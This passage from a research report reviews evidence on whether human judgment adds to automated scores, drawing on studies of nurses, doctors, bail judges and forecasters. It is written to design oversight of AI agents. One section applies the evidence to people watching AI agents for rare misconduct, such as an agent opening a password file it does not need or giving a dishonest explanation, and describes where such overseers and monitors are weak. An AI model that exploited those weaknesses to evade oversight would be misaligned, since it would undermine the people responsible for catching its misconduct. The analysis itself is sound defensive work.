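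The nurses suspected deterioration 492 times. The researchers defined suspicion as a score of 3 or 4, or a score of 2 with a request for a clinician to come. Three reviewers examined each case without knowing the nurse's score. They counted a deterioration as real if at least two of them thought the patient was getting significantly worse and would have benefited from a doctor's visit. They confirmed 380 of the 492, or 77%. This is a much higher share than in any cell of the earlier example, but the standard is fairly lenient, because many patients who would benefit from a doctor's visit are in no great danger.

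Transfer to intensive care is a stricter outcome. On an average day, 0.15% of patients needed it. The risk rose to 2.6% after a worry score of 3 or 4 and to 5.8% after a score of 4.

A score of 3 or 4 multiplied the odds of a transfer by 17.8 (its likelihood ratio), and a score of 4 alone multiplied them by 40.4. The paper's discussion section wrongly gives the higher figure for all scores of 3 or more. A transfer was still unlikely even after a score of 4, since about 94 of every 100 patients with that score stayed out of intensive care over the next day.

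The strength of the nurses' worry was therefore informative in this hospital. Romero-Brufau and colleagues argue that nurses meet the conditions for learning to recognise patterns, because they observe patients closely and repeatedly and get rapid, consistent feedback. A nurse often learns by the end of her shift whether her worry was right.

But worry can also bring about the outcome it seems to predict. When a nurse's worry rose to 2 or more, she called a clinician at least 93% of the time. A score of 4 was followed by a call to the hospital's emergency team within a day 63% of the time. Some patients may have gone to intensive care partly because a nurse was worried, while similar patients with calmer nurses stayed on the ward. The problem is milder than with the typhoid doctor, because clinicians examined many of these patients before deciding. It probably still makes the likelihood ratios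 too high, and nobody knows by how much.

The study also didn't separate out the patients whose automated score was normal. This matters for a mismatch trigger because a worried nurse may often have been reacting to the same vital signs as the score. The researchers infer that worry reflected more than vital signs because it predicted transfers better than most published early warning scores did. But other researchers had tested those scores on other patients, so the comparison is weak.

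It is also unclear how much the worry depended on the individual nurse. A second, senior nurse rated the patient independently in 611 patient-shifts, and the two agreed 93% of the time on whether the patient was deteriorating. But about 98% of all start-of-shift scores were 0 or 1, so two nurses who assigned scores at random in those proportions would agree about 96% of the time. The 611 patient-shifts may have included more doubtful patients than usual, which would lower the agreement expected by chance, but the 93% is still weak evidence that two nurses worry about the same patients.

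### Worry when the other signal looks normal

*Clinicians' gut feeling about serious infections in children* (Van den Bruel, Thompson and colleagues, 2012) reports a more direct test. General practitioners and community paediatricians in Belgium recorded two judgments at the end of each consultation. The first was a clinical impression based on the child's history, appearance and examination. The second was whether the doctor had a gut feeling that something was wrong, even without knowing why.

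The clinical assessment suggested a mild illness in 3,369 children, but six of them later went into hospital with a serious infection. Doctors had a gut feeling about 46 of the 3,369, including two of the six. Acting on those feelings could have caught these two cases, but would also have produced 44 false alarms. The likelihood ratio was 25.5, and the chance of serious infection was 4.3% when the doctor had a gut feeling, compared with 0.18% across the whole group. That is well above the 1.25% cut-off in the earlier example, and means 23 second looks for each serious infection found.

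The estimate is very uncertain because it is based on only two children, and its 95% confidence interval runs from 7.9 to 82. The same doctor also made both judgments, so the clinical impression is only a stand-in for an automated monitor, which might have missed different children.

The odds that the doctor had a gut feeling were 36 times as high if the parents thought this illness was different from earlier ones. The child's drowsiness, breathing and weight loss also played a part, but temperature didn't. Much of the doctor's extra information therefore came from the parents, and a score that uses only vital signs would miss it. *Early Warning Scores to Support Continuous Wireless Vital Sign Monitoring* reports something similar on hospital wards. Among patients who went on to have complications, a common reason for a nurse's worry was that the patient reported feeling worse.

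The Belgian data also suggest that doctors don't always act on these feelings. In the whole study, 21 children went into hospital with a serious infection. Doctors had not referred nine of them at the first visit, though they had a gut feeling about four of those nine. A fixed rule for escalation might have helped in those four cases. Van den Bruel and colleagues recommend that a gut feeling always lead to a full examination, advice from a more experienced clinician, and careful instructions to the parents about what to watch for. They don't recommend sending every such child to hospital, which could overwhelm emergency departments.

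Dutch researchers turned nurses' worry into a checklist to use alongside vital-sign criteria. *Surgical ward nurses' responses to worry* (2018) lists its nine indicators: breathing, circulation, temperature, mental state, agitation, pain, an unexpected course of recovery, the patient's own report of feeling unwell, and the nurse's subjective observation. According to Romero-Brufau and colleagues, the checklist improved on criteria that used vital signs alone. But breathing, circulation and temperature are close to what an early warning score already measures, so some of the improvement may come from observing the same signs more carefully. An improvement across all patients also doesn't show how well worry works when the score is low.

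Hospital records have the same problem. In interviews, nurses describe a sixth sense or "just knowing". But *Nurses' worry or concern and early recognition of deteriorating patients* looked at five studies of emergency calls that staff had made because of worry, and none listed intuition as a reason. The reasons listed were signs such as low oxygen, chest pain and drowsiness. Staff may find it easier to justify a call with a symptom than with a feeling, or many "worry" calls may be responses to symptoms. Either way, a count of worry calls isn't necessarily a count of human-only flags.

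The largest test is a Danish trial of the adjustable score described earlier. Nielsen, Langkjær and colleagues (2022), in *Clinical assessment as a part of an early warning score*, randomly assigned eight hospitals to start with either the standard score or the version nurses could adjust, then switched them. Among 90,964 patients, 4.6% died within 30 days under the adjustable score and 4.3% under the standard one. The researchers had decided in advance to accept a difference of up to half a percentage point, and the result stayed just within that margin. But they advise caution with surgical patients, because more of them died under the adjustable score. The nurses' adjustments saved almost no work, reducing the average number of scorings from 3.14 to 3.10 per patient per day.

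This result is disappointing for anyone who expects nurses' judgment to add a lot, but the trial didn't test escalation. Nurses could lower a score as well as raise it, so harm from misplaced reassurance may have cancelled out any benefit from extra concern. Some nurses may also have hesitated to change scores. In *Nurses' Experiences and Perceptions of two Early Warning Score systems*, an interview study at six Danish hospitals, nurses said they feared making mistakes when they did so.

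### Evidence that gut feelings add little

The strongest contrary evidence comes from English general practice. In *What gives rise to clinician gut feeling, its influence on management decisions*, Turnbull, Lucas and colleagues (2018) followed 8,394 children with a cough and a respiratory infection. For 20% of them, clinicians reported a gut feeling that something was wrong. Of that 20%, 1.8% went into hospital within 30 days, compared with 0.7% of the rest.

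Gut feeling predicted admission, but it added almost nothing to what the clinicians had already written down. When the researchers adjusted for the child's age and for signs such as wheezing, fever and recession (the skin pulling in around the ribs as the child breathes), the odds ratio for admission fell from 2.47 to 1.11, with a confidence interval of 0.65 to 1.89. An odds ratio of 1 would mean no association. A monitor with access to the same signs would have made the clinicians' gut feelings nearly redundant. The feelings still strongly affected treatment, with clinicians prescribing antibiotics to 82% of the children they had a gut feeling about and 26% of the others.

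One objection is that these clinicians weren't reporting gut feelings in the Belgian sense. They reported a gut feeling for one child in five, and crackling sounds in the chest raised the odds of one more than fourteenfold, so many of them probably meant only that the child was ill. Turnbull and colleagues acknowledge this, and they also checked a subgroup of 242 children whose illness the clinician had rated as mild despite a gut feeling. The odds ratio for admission in this group was 1.26, with an interval from 0.38 to 4.13.

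The Belgian figures, converted to the same measure, give an odds ratio of about 38, with an interval that starts near 7. The two intervals don't overlap, so chance alone doesn't easily explain the difference. But the Belgian researchers counted only confirmed serious infections, while the English ones counted any admission for a respiratory infection, including croup and viral wheezing. The English form also had no question about whether the parents thought this illness was unlike earlier ones, which was the main source of the Belgian doctors' feelings. And both results depend on a handful of sick children, two in Belgium and, judging from the odds ratio of 1.26, only about three among the 242 in England.

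In *Prospective Observational Study on the Prevalence and Diagnostic Value*, Oliva-Fanlo, March and colleagues (2022) asked 155 Spanish general practitioners about 1,487 adult patients. These doctors also had the feeling often, reporting a "sense of alarm" in 22% of consultations. Within two months, 12% of the patients they felt alarmed about were newly diagnosed with cancer or another serious disease. The table compares the four studies that give enough detail. The English likelihood ratio is calculated from the numbers of children admitted.

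| Study | How often the overseer flagged | Likelihood ratio | Chance of a bad outcome, before and after a flag |
|---|---|---|---|
| Romero-Brufau and colleagues, worry of 3 or 4 | Under 2% of patient-shifts | 17.8 | 0.15% to 2.6% |
| Van den Bruel and colleagues, illness looked mild | 1.4% of children | 25.5 | 0.18% to 4.3% |
| Turnbull and colleagues, all children | 20% of children | 1.9 | 0.9% to 1.8% |
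| Oliva-Fanlo and colleagues | 22% of consultations | 2.8 | 4.6% to 12% |

Flags from overseers who rarely raised them were much stronger evidence than flags from those who flagged one case in five. This fits the earlier calculation, in which the overseer's false alarm rate mattered most, although four studies with different outcomes can't prove it. In Spain, a doctor's sense of alarm was fairly weak evidence, but serious disease was common enough that about one alarm in eight was correct.

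### Does experience help?

At the Mayo Clinic, reviewers confirmed 68% of the deteriorations suspected by nurses with less than a year's experience and 79% of those suspected by more experienced nurses, a difference that was barely statistically significant. Experience appears to help with cancer too. *Understanding the role of GPs' gut feelings in diagnosing cancer* (Friedemann Smith, Drew and colleagues, 2020), a review of 12 articles, describes a study of 59 Dutch general practitioners. When GPs with more than 15 years' experience referred patients because of a gut feeling, 43% of the patients were diagnosed with cancer within three months, compared with 26% for less experienced GPs.

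The studies of sick children are less encouraging. In Belgium, senior doctors had gut feelings less often than junior doctors, and their feelings were no more accurate. Van den Bruel and colleagues suggest that doctors come to include the relevant signs in their ordinary assessment over time. In England, experienced clinicians reported gut feelings more often, but Turnbull and colleagues found no evidence that experience made those feelings more accurate. By contrast, *Value of parental concern and clinician's gut feeling*, a study of feverish children, reports that a clinician's feeling that a child was seriously ill generally had limited value, and less when the clinician was a trainee doctor.

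Kahneman and Klein's second condition may explain part of this, since experience only helps if people find out how their cases ended. A general practitioner who sends a child home may never hear the outcome. But Dutch general practitioners work under similar conditions, and their gut feelings about cancer did improve, perhaps because hospitals report back on the patients they refer. No one has tested that explanation directly.

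The cancer results may also overstate the accuracy of doctors' gut feelings. Across four studies, the odds of a cancer diagnosis were about four times as high when the doctor had recorded a gut feeling. But in one of those studies, from Norway, doctors investigated 89.5% of the patients they had a gut feeling about and 30.6% of the others. Doctors who investigate more find more cancers, so some of the apparent accuracy probably comes from the extra tests.

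### Detecting lies

When cues are poor and feedback is scarce, as in lie detection, intuition can be little better than guessing. Charles Bond and Bella DePaulo's meta-analysis *Accuracy of Deception Judgments* (2006) combined results from more than 24,000 people who had judged, without special training or equipment, whether someone was lying. They were right 54% of the time, compared with the 50% expected from guessing. They recognised 47% of the lies but mistook 39% of the true statements for lies.

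The likelihood ratio of a verdict of "lying" is therefore 47 ÷ 39, or about 1.2. If 1% of statements were lies, this verdict would raise the chance of a lie to 1.2%, which is below the 1.25% cut-off even before considering the monitor's output. People have a lifetime of practice at listening to others, but they get little feedback because successful lies usually stay hidden.

### People who watch for AI misconduct

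A person who watches AI agents for rare misconduct is in a worse position than a ward nurse on both conditions. Still, some misconduct may leave regular cues. For example, an overseer could learn to notice when an agent opens a password file it doesn't need for its task. But if she has to decide whether the agent's explanation is honest, her task is closer to lie detection, and nurses' performance is a poor guide to hers. A later section covers experiments on deception by AI systems.

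The larger problem is that the overseer gets little feedback. Suppose that one action in 10,000 is bad and she glances at 200 a day. She will see a bad one about every 50 working days, and she will only learn from it if someone later establishes that it was bad. A mismatch trigger gives her some feedback, since reviewers look at the cases that only she or only the monitor flagged. But she hears nothing about the cases that neither flagged, so she never learns which signs they both missed. Bad cases are also easier to miss because they are rare (see the later discussion of scarce reviewers). Kahneman and Klein think the cues for spotting the few loans that will default are weak because defaults are so rare, and they recommend algorithms for the task.

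An overseer who sees thousands of normal actions may still learn to recognise a departure from them without ever having seen misconduct. Van den Bruel and colleagues cite research suggesting that a clinician's gut feeling depends more on knowing what is normal than on knowing the disease, and Kahneman and Klein treat noticing that a situation is anomalous as a mark of expertise. On this view, "this agent doesn't usually work like this" is a better reason to escalate than "I think this agent is lying". But most unusual actions are harmless, and a new model may behave differently enough to make the overseer's sense of normal out of date.

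An organisation would need many confirmed bad cases to measure how good its overseers' gut judgments are. The Belgian researchers followed thousands of children and still couldn't tell whether the likelihood ratio was nearer 8 or 80, because only six of the children who had looked mildly ill turned out to be seriously ill. A company with a handful of confirmed incidents would be just as uncertain. Planting realistic test cases among the real ones would give overseers practice and prompt feedback, and would give the company more known cases for measuring their accuracy. But this would help only if real misconduct left the same cues as the planted cases.

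## Do people who overrule a score know something it does not?

An overseer can judge cases well and still add nothing to the monitor, if the score already reflects everything she notices. The psychologist Paul Meehl, whose book *Clinical versus Statistical Prediction* (1954) compared experts with formulas, used the example of a broken leg to explain when a person should overrule a formula. Suppose a formula predicts from a professor's habits that he will almost certainly go to the cinema tonight. Someone who knows that he broke his leg this morning should ignore the prediction. The formula does not include broken legs, because they are too rare to have appeared in the data used to build it.

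A broken leg is easy to verify, and it almost guarantees that the professor will stay at home. Most reasons for overruling a score are harder to verify and less conclusive. A nurse who thinks a patient has gone quiet may be mistaken, and quiet patients are often fine.

Meehl, Robyn Dawes and David Faust argued in 1989 that clinicians who are free to overrule a formula find so many exceptions that they ruin more predictions than they correct. This can happen even to someone who never misses a real exception. Suppose a formula is right nine times in ten, and a person checking 1,000 of its predictions finds the one real exception but also mistakes 20 other cases for exceptions. She overturns 21 predictions, about 18 of which would have been right.

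Imaginary broken legs, where a person wrongly sees an exception to the score, do less damage when the person can only escalate, because a reviewer can reject them. At 2 units per review, as in the earlier example, reviewing those 21 cases would take 42 units, and no correct predictions would have to be lost. Most of the field evidence comes from people who overruled scores outright, and they have to be right more often than people whose disagreement only triggers a review. But a trigger is still only useful if overseers find some real exceptions.

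### A test for private information

Alur, Laine and colleagues (2023), in *Auditing for Human Expertise*, devised a test of whether experts use private information. It needs three things for each past case: the algorithm's inputs, the expert's prediction and the outcome. The steps are:

1. Pair up cases whose inputs are identical, or as close as possible.
2. Add up the errors in the expert's predictions for those cases.
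3. Toss a coin for each pair and, if it lands heads, swap the expert's two predictions. Then add up the errors again.
4. Repeat step 3 many times, and count how often the shuffled predictions fit the outcomes better than the real ones did, breaking ties at random.

If the expert relies only on the inputs, plus some random noise, shuffling predictions between cases with identical inputs makes no difference to accuracy on average. The shuffled predictions will then be more accurate than the real ones about half the time. If they almost never are, the expert has distinguished cases that no algorithm using only those inputs could tell apart. The test's null hypothesis is Y ⊥ Ŷ | X, which means that, given the inputs X, the expert's prediction Ŷ adds no information about the outcome Y.

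An expert can pass the test while being much less accurate than the algorithm. Suppose two patients have identical records and an algorithm predicts a 20-day stay for both. One stays 21 days and the other 19, because the first has nobody at home to look after him, which the record doesn't mention. A doctor who has talked to them predicts 12 and 10 days. She is off by 9 days each time and the algorithm by only 1. But her squared errors add up to 162, and swapping her predictions would raise the total to 170, so she has put the patients in the right order. Her accuracy is poor because she misjudges the recorded facts, but comparing patients with identical records cancels out that error. Someone who saw both the doctor's and the algorithm's predictions could start from the algorithm's 20 days and add a day for the patient she expected to stay longer.

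Alur and colleagues found this pattern among emergency doctors deciding whether to admit patients with bleeding in the stomach or bowel. The monitor was the Glasgow-Blatchford score, which combines nine facts such as pulse, haemoglobin and whether the patient has fainted. It leaves out blood-thinning drugs, which can make bleeding worse, though a doctor can ask about them. The data covered 3,617 patients at three hospitals. A bad outcome was an urgent procedure to stop the bleeding, death within 30 days, or a return to hospital within 30 days of being sent home.

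The doctors admitted 86% of the patients, though only about 42% had a bad outcome, so their decisions were right 55% of the time. Admitting everyone with a score above 1 would have been right 60% of the time, and using a cut-off of 7 would have raised that to 79%. The doctors were less accurate partly because they were cautious. They sent home only about 1% of the patients who went on to have a bad outcome, while the cut-off of 7 would have sent home 27%.

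The doctors passed the test easily. Of 1,000 pairs of patients with identical inputs, only 44 differed in both decision and outcome, so only in those did swapping the decisions change the number of errors. In 42 of the 44, the doctors had admitted the patient who turned out to need it and sent the other home, compared with about 22 expected by chance.

This is strong evidence that the doctors had private information, but it doesn't show how useful that information was, since it made a visible difference in so few pairs. The result may also slightly overstate what they knew, because admission, like a nurse's worry, can help bring about the outcome it predicts. Patients in the hospital can get an urgent procedure more easily than patients at home. The hospitals' routines limit this problem, because a specialist usually decides on the procedure, and patients who come back after being sent home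 are also counted.

An organisation can also pair cases by the monitor's score instead of its inputs, which tests whether an overseer adds anything to the current monitor. If she passes this easier test but fails the original, she uses the inputs better than the monitor does, and a better monitor could replace her. The gut feelings of the English clinicians in the previous section seem to fit this pattern, because they no longer predicted hospital admission once the researchers adjusted for signs that the clinicians had written down.

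### Where human judgment adds something

An organisation that knows an expert has something to add still needs to know when to listen to her. Alur, Raghavan and Shah (2024), in *Human Expertise in Algorithmic Prediction*, proposed using human judgment only within groups of cases that the algorithms cannot tell apart. The organisation first chooses a class of algorithms it could realistically use. It then sorts past cases into groups in which no algorithm in the class usefully predicts who will have the bad outcome. Finally, it fits a simple equation in each group that predicts the outcome from the human judgment. The equation gives that judgment a weight of zero if the human predictions don't track the outcomes in the group.

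The researchers proved how much this gains. Within each group:

squared error with human judgment + 4 × Cov(Y, Ŷ)² ≤ squared error of any algorithm in the class + 2α

Here the squared errors are averages, Cov(Y, Ŷ) is the covariance between outcomes and human predictions in that group, and α is the largest covariance between any algorithm's predictions and the outcomes in that group. If the grouping is good, α is close to zero, and any real covariance between human predictions and outcomes guarantees an improvement.

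They tried the method on 500 chest X-rays, looking for a collapsed lung or part of one. Three radiologists did about as well overall as eight leading algorithms. But all eight algorithms flagged the same 148 patients (29.6%), so they could not distinguish among them. The radiologists could partly tell these patients apart, and one of them correctly cleared 43% of the healthy patients in this group while still catching 84% of those who weren't healthy.

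A radiologist who clears one of these patients creates what this report calls a monitor-only flag. The published rates imply that 106 of the 148 patients had the condition and 42 did not, so we can count how often the radiologists were right to disagree.

| | Patients cleared | Actually healthy | Had the condition |
|---|---|---|---|
| Radiologist 1 | 35 | 18 | 17 |
| Radiologist 2 | 49 | 20 | 29 |
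| Radiologist 3 | 15 | 8 | 7 |

A clearance from a radiologist raised the chance that the patient was healthy from 28% to between 41% and 53%. That is useful information, but letting the radiologists overrule the algorithms would have replaced false alarms with a similar or larger number of misses. Cases with nearly even odds are better suited to a third opinion than to an override.

The radiologists had no information that the algorithms lacked. Both saw only the X-ray, but they read it differently. The majority vote of five other radiologists counted as the correct answer, which may favour human readers if radiologists share habits that the algorithms lack.

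Alur, Laine and colleagues (2024), in *Integrating Expert Judgment and Algorithmic Decision Making*, applied the method to the bleeding patients, with modest gains. They sorted the patients into seven groups that simple decision trees could not subdivide usefully. Among 724 patients held back for checking, adding the doctors' decisions lowered the average squared error from 0.144 to 0.136, which could easily be chance. The doctors' judgment added most in one group. A policy that consulted them only about that group, and admitted or discharged everyone else automatically, would have made 86% of the decisions without a doctor. It would have cut the admission rate among patients who didn't need admission from 77% to 54%. But it would have caught 97.4% of bad outcomes, below the 99% minimum in guidelines, so a hospital probably couldn't adopt it. Still, it is encouraging for an organisation short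 of reviewers that the value of a person's judgment can be concentrated in so few cases.

### Access to information the score lacks

Screeners at the child-welfare hotline in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, got an accidental advantage over their risk-scoring program when its data feed broke. The screeners decide which reports of possible abuse or neglect to investigate. The county gave them the program in August 2016, and it uses public records to produce a risk score from 1 to 20. If the predicted chance that a child will end up in care is high enough, the program labels the investigation mandatory, and a screener who wants to close the case needs a supervisor's approval.

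*A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova, 2020) studied what happened when some database queries wrongly returned zeros. Most displayed scores were still right or nearly right, but some were well off. The researchers recalculated the scores with the correct inputs and examined the screeners' decisions in 11,802 cases. The screeners had sent 66% of all cases labelled mandatory for investigation, but only 57% of those labelled mandatory by mistake. They did better with scores that were too low. When the displayed score was 11 to 15, they sent almost 60% of cases for investigation if the true score was higher, and about 30% otherwise.

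The later visits support the screeners' judgment. In that same range of displayed scores, social workers accepted more than half of the investigated families whose displayed score had been too low for services, compared with 15% of the others. This matters because the social workers had met the families, while a recalculated score is only a prediction. The figures leave out the cases that the screeners closed, so they don't show how many families the screeners wrongly passed over.

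The screeners still investigated most of the cases with a mistaken mandatory label, and below the top range of scores they showed little sign of noticing when a score was too high. Their advantage was that they could look up the correct records, which the algorithm would also have used if the queries had worked. The study is therefore good evidence that people can protect an organisation against a faulty monitor, but weaker evidence that they know things a working monitor would miss. De-Arteaga and colleagues point out that these screeners had learned the job before the score existed, and they wonder whether later recruits would do as well.

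Some disagreements with a score may not be deliberate. *How Do (Human) Child Welfare Workers Respond to Machine-Generated Risk Scores?* (Eiermann, Fitzpatrick and colleagues, 2026) analysed transcripts of caseworkers' discussions and found that the caseworkers disregarded middling scores and paid attention to extreme ones. A decision that conflicts with a middling score may therefore just be the decision they would have made without it.

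*Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence* (Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues, 2023) gives cleaner evidence that extra information helps, because the researchers controlled who received it. They showed 227 professional radiologists chest X-rays alone, with an AI tool's predictions, with the patient's clinical history, or with both. The history included the treating doctor's reasons for the scan, vital signs and laboratory results, none of which the AI tool had. Radiologists made better diagnoses when they had the history.

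Human review can also help when the reviewer and the algorithm appear to have the same information. The American lending platform LendingClub set interest rates by algorithm but picked some borrowers at random for human verification. *Second Opinions* (Woo, Kim and Ryu, 2026) uses the platform's loan data from 2007 to 2020 to compare borrowers with identical credit profiles who differed only in whether a person had reviewed them. Reviewed borrowers paid higher rates, and the size of the human adjustment helped predict who would default, even after accounting for the algorithm's rate.

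Random selection matters because when people choose which cases to overrule, a researcher can't easily separate the value of their judgment from the peculiarities of those cases. Random selection still leaves one other explanation, that higher rates might themselves push borrowers into default. Woo and colleagues used a 2016 disruption to LendingClub's funding to separate the two effects, and concluded that the adjustments mainly reflected existing risk. They credit the reviewers with processing the same information differently, and think some of the increase was just caution. Verification may also have turned up facts that never reached the recorded credit profile, in which case some of the reviewers' advantage was private information.

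By contrast, *Managers versus Machines* (2022) reports that bank managers often moved a commercial loan's rating well away from the one their bank's scorecard had assigned, but that fairly simple algorithms could reproduce their choices with more than 95% accuracy, mostly from financial variables. Much of what looked like intuition was therefore a pattern that the bank could have built into the scorecard. The remaining few per cent could be noise, but they would also include any real broken-leg cases, which are too rare for an algorithm to learn.

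When people oversee AI agents, how much they know that the monitor doesn't depends on what information the developer gives it. If the overseer and the monitor read the same log of an agent's actions, neither sees more of what the agent did. The overseer may still know that the company has frozen all changes to its database this week, or that the employee whose account the agent is using is on leave. The developer could give the monitor such facts once somebody thought of them, which would leave the overseer with an advantage only on facts nobody anticipated.

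### Skill in using it

A study of bail judges shows that access alone is not enough. *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion* (Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, 2023) examined 37,855 cases before 62 judges in a large mid-Atlantic US city. The judges decided whom to release before trial, and by law could consider only the risk that a defendant would miss court or commit a new offence. An algorithm recommended release or detention. The judges detained 12% of the defendants it recommended releasing and released 54% of those it recommended detaining.

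Those overrides are hard to judge because nobody learns what a detained defendant would have done if released. To estimate this, Angelova and colleagues relied on the court having assigned cases to judges more or less at random. When a judge releases nearly everyone below a given risk score, researchers can see how that whole group behaves. They extrapolated from the more lenient judges to estimate how much misconduct would have occurred under the algorithm at any release rate. They then compared each judge with the algorithm at that judge's own release rate, so that lenient judges didn't look bad just for being lenient.

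Their results are close to what Meehl feared. They estimate that 90% of the judges did worse than the algorithm and that 69% did worse than releasing the same number of defendants at random, though the second figure is imprecise, with a standard error of 14 percentage points. On average, the judges' discretion raised the misconduct rate by 2.4 percentage points. Of the defendants the judges released, 15.9% missed court or faced a new arrest, compared with an estimated 14.7% if everybody had been released.

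The other 10% of judges did better than the algorithm. To see why, the researchers split the judges into a stronger and a weaker group. The split was rough, since the stronger group included every judge with more than a one-in-ten chance of beating the algorithm. The two groups overrode the algorithm about equally often, at similar risk scores and for similar-looking defendants. They also had much the same private information, because judges generally decided from a written report before the hearing. The report included facts the algorithm ignored, such as the defendant's address and any warning from a court officer that the defendant might harm someone.

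The groups used those facts differently. The researchers built models that imitated each group's decisions using only the algorithm's inputs. The stronger judges did better than their model, so whatever else they used helped, while the weaker judges did worse than theirs, so their extra information hurt their decisions. The weaker judges were harsher on defendants with no telephone number or an out-of-state address, neither of which predicts risk well, and more lenient than the stronger judges on defendants whose reports contained a serious warning. They also said in a survey that they gave more weight to demographic factors such as race, while the stronger judges gave more weight to mental health, drug use and money.

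The weaker judges also overreacted to irrelevant events. After a hearing about someone arrested for a serious violent crime while on pretrial release, their release rate for unrelated defendants fell by 5.6 percentage points over the next four shifts, while the stronger judges' rate barely changed. An overseer who has just dealt with a frightening incident might flag more cases for the same reason, and those mismatches would carry little information about the cases.

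The radiologists in the experiment made a different mistake. The AI tool was more accurate than 78% of them, yet seeing its predictions didn't improve their diagnoses on average, even though their estimates moved towards those predictions. Seeing the predictions helped when the tool was confident and did harm when it was uncertain.

Agarwal and colleagues attribute this to two errors. The radiologists gave the tool's predictions too little weight, and they treated those predictions as independent of their own reading, although both came partly from the same image. The first error alone would only lose some of the tool's benefit, but ignoring the overlap can make a diagnosis worse. Suppose a radiologist thinks a patient has a 10% chance of a disease, and then sees a shadow that should multiply the odds by 4, which raises the chance to 31%. The tool's prediction is based on the same shadow.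 If she treats it as new evidence and multiplies the odds by 4 again, she arrives at 64%, when the chance should still be 31%.

The researchers conclude that, unless radiologists can learn to avoid these errors, a hospital should give most cases either to a radiologist or to the tool, and seldom to a radiologist who can see the tool's prediction. This supports collecting an overseer's verdict before she sees the monitor's score, because she can contribute what she knows without having to combine it with the score. It also means a tie-breaker who sees both verdicts may make the same errors.

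### Finding the good overriders

An organisation would like to know in advance whose disagreements to take seriously. Among the bail judges, skill didn't depend measurably on years on the job, a law degree or how often a judge overrode the algorithm. Only a background in law enforcement predicted skill, and judges who had one were less likely to be in the stronger group. That may be a coincidence, with so many characteristics tested on 62 people.

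Past performance was a better guide. The researchers used how each judge did in the first half of their cases to predict how they would do in the second. A judge predicted to do one percentage point worse than the algorithm did about 0.7 points worse, so some judges were consistently better than others. But even with about 600 cases per judge and misconduct in roughly one case in seven, most estimates were too noisy to show reliably which individual judges were better.

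This is much harder when bad cases are rare. In the earlier example, the monitor clears 9,425 of 10,000 cases, and 20 of those are bad. If the organisation pairs cleared cases with similar scores and runs the swapping test, only about 20 pairs will contain one bad case and one good one. An overseer who catches 60% of the monitor's misses and wrongly flags 10% of good cases will flag only the bad case in about 11 of those pairs and only the good case in about one. Coin flips would give a result that good about three times in a thousand, so she would pass. If she catches only 30% of the monitor's misses, those counts become about five and one, and coin flips would give a result that good about one time in nine.

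The organisation also has to find those 20 bad cases, which the monitor cleared and the overseer may have cleared too. If one case in 10,000 is bad instead of one in 100, the organisation needs a million cases to run the same test.

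## What do studies of combined forecasts say about large and small disagreements?

An organisation that can't tell which overseers to trust can still combine their judgments with the monitor's scores, most simply by averaging the two. Forecasting research is useful for judging whether this works, because forecasts can be checked against actual sales figures and election results. The same records show whether a wide gap between a person's forecast and a model's is a sign that one of them is badly wrong.

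### Why averaging reduces error

Suppose a person puts the probability of an event at h and a model puts it at m. The outcome y is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. A common measure of accuracy is the squared error, which is (h − y)² for the person and (m − y)² for the model. Its average over many questions is the Brier score, which is 0 for a perfect forecaster and 0.25 for someone who always answers 50%.

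Call the person's error a = h − y and the model's error b = m − y. The error of their average is then (a + b)/2. Its square is (a² + 2ab + b²)/4, which equals (a² + b²)/2 − (a − b)²/4. The outcome cancels out of a − b and leaves h − m, so:

squared error of the average = mean of the two squared errors − (h − m)²/4

If h = 0.7, m = 0.2 and the event happens (y = 1), the squared errors are 0.09 and 0.64, with a mean of 0.365. The gap is 0.5, and a quarter of its square is 0.0625. The average forecast is 0.45, and its squared error is 0.3025, which equals 0.365 − 0.0625.

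The wider the gap between the two forecasts, the more averaging them improves on picking one at random. But in this example the person's forecast had an error of 0.09, so averaging was much worse than using hers alone. If the event had not happened, the gap and the 0.0625 gain from averaging would have been the same, but the model's forecast would have been better, with an error of 0.04 against her 0.49. The size of the gap therefore doesn't show which forecast is more accurate.

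On a single yes-or-no question, the average can never beat the better forecast, because both forecasts fall on the same side of the outcome. It can do so over many questions, if the person is better on some and the model on others. Rearranging the identity shows when the average beats whichever of the two has the better overall record:

difference between their Brier scores < half the average squared gap

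A slightly less accurate partner is therefore worth averaging with if the two forecasters often disagree, but a much less accurate one usually isn't. Forecasters who make the same mistakes disagree less, so averaging them helps less. *Diversity is the Strength of the AI Crowd* (2026), a study of language models on 113 tournament questions, likewise concludes that the best teams combine accurate forecasters whose errors are not closely correlated.

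### Half model, half manager

In the best-known test of equal weights, *Database Models and Managerial Intuition* (Blattberg and Hoch, 1990) compared managers' forecasts with those of simple statistical models in five business situations. A combination of the two forecasts beat each one alone in all five. On average, the combination's R², the share of the variation in outcomes that a forecast accounts for, was 0.09 higher than that of the better single forecast, a gain of 16%. Blattberg and Hoch obtained this figure by cross-validation, testing each combination on cases they had not used to fit it.

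Blattberg and Hoch also wanted to isolate intuition, the part of a manager's forecast that the model's data can't reproduce. Their method was to predict the manager's forecast from the data and look at what was left over. Suppose a manager expects to sell 1,200 coats, and an equation based on prices and past sales predicts that she would expect 1,000. The remaining 200 could be intuition or noise. If such remainders help predict actual sales across many products, the manager is adding something the model missed.

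Their rule of thumb, "50% model + 50% manager", is attractive to an organisation with few confirmed outcomes because it has no weights to estimate. But it suits forecasters of roughly similar accuracy, and these five cases don't show that an overseer who raises many false alarms deserves half the weight.

### Large and small changes to sales forecasts

At many companies, software produces a sales forecast and managers then change it, instead of averaging it with their own. The size of the change measures how strongly the managers disagree with the software, so researchers can use these records to judge whether large disagreements are better founded than small ones.

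Fildes, Goodwin and colleagues (2009) collected more than 60,000 forecasts from four companies for *Effective forecasting and judgmental adjustments*. *Good and Bad Judgment in Forecasting* (Fildes and Goodwin, 2007) describes the four as a national retailer, a food company, a drug company and a maker of cleaning products, all based in Britain. Managers adjusted most of the three manufacturers' forecasts, including over 90% at the food company. The retailer's forecasters adjusted only about 8%, but they had more than 26,000 forecasts to handle each week.

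The adjustments improved accuracy on average in three of the four companies. Outside the retailer, they cut the average percentage error by 3.6 points. The 2006 working-paper version by Fildes, Goodwin and colleagues, *Producing more efficient demand forecasts*, breaks the adjustments down by size and direction. The table gives the share of adjustments that moved the forecast the right way. "Small" means smaller than the median adjustment.

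| | Small upward | Large upward | Small downward | Large downward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Manufacturers | 55% | 74% | 63% | 79% |
| Retailer | 36% | 61% | 77% | 82% |

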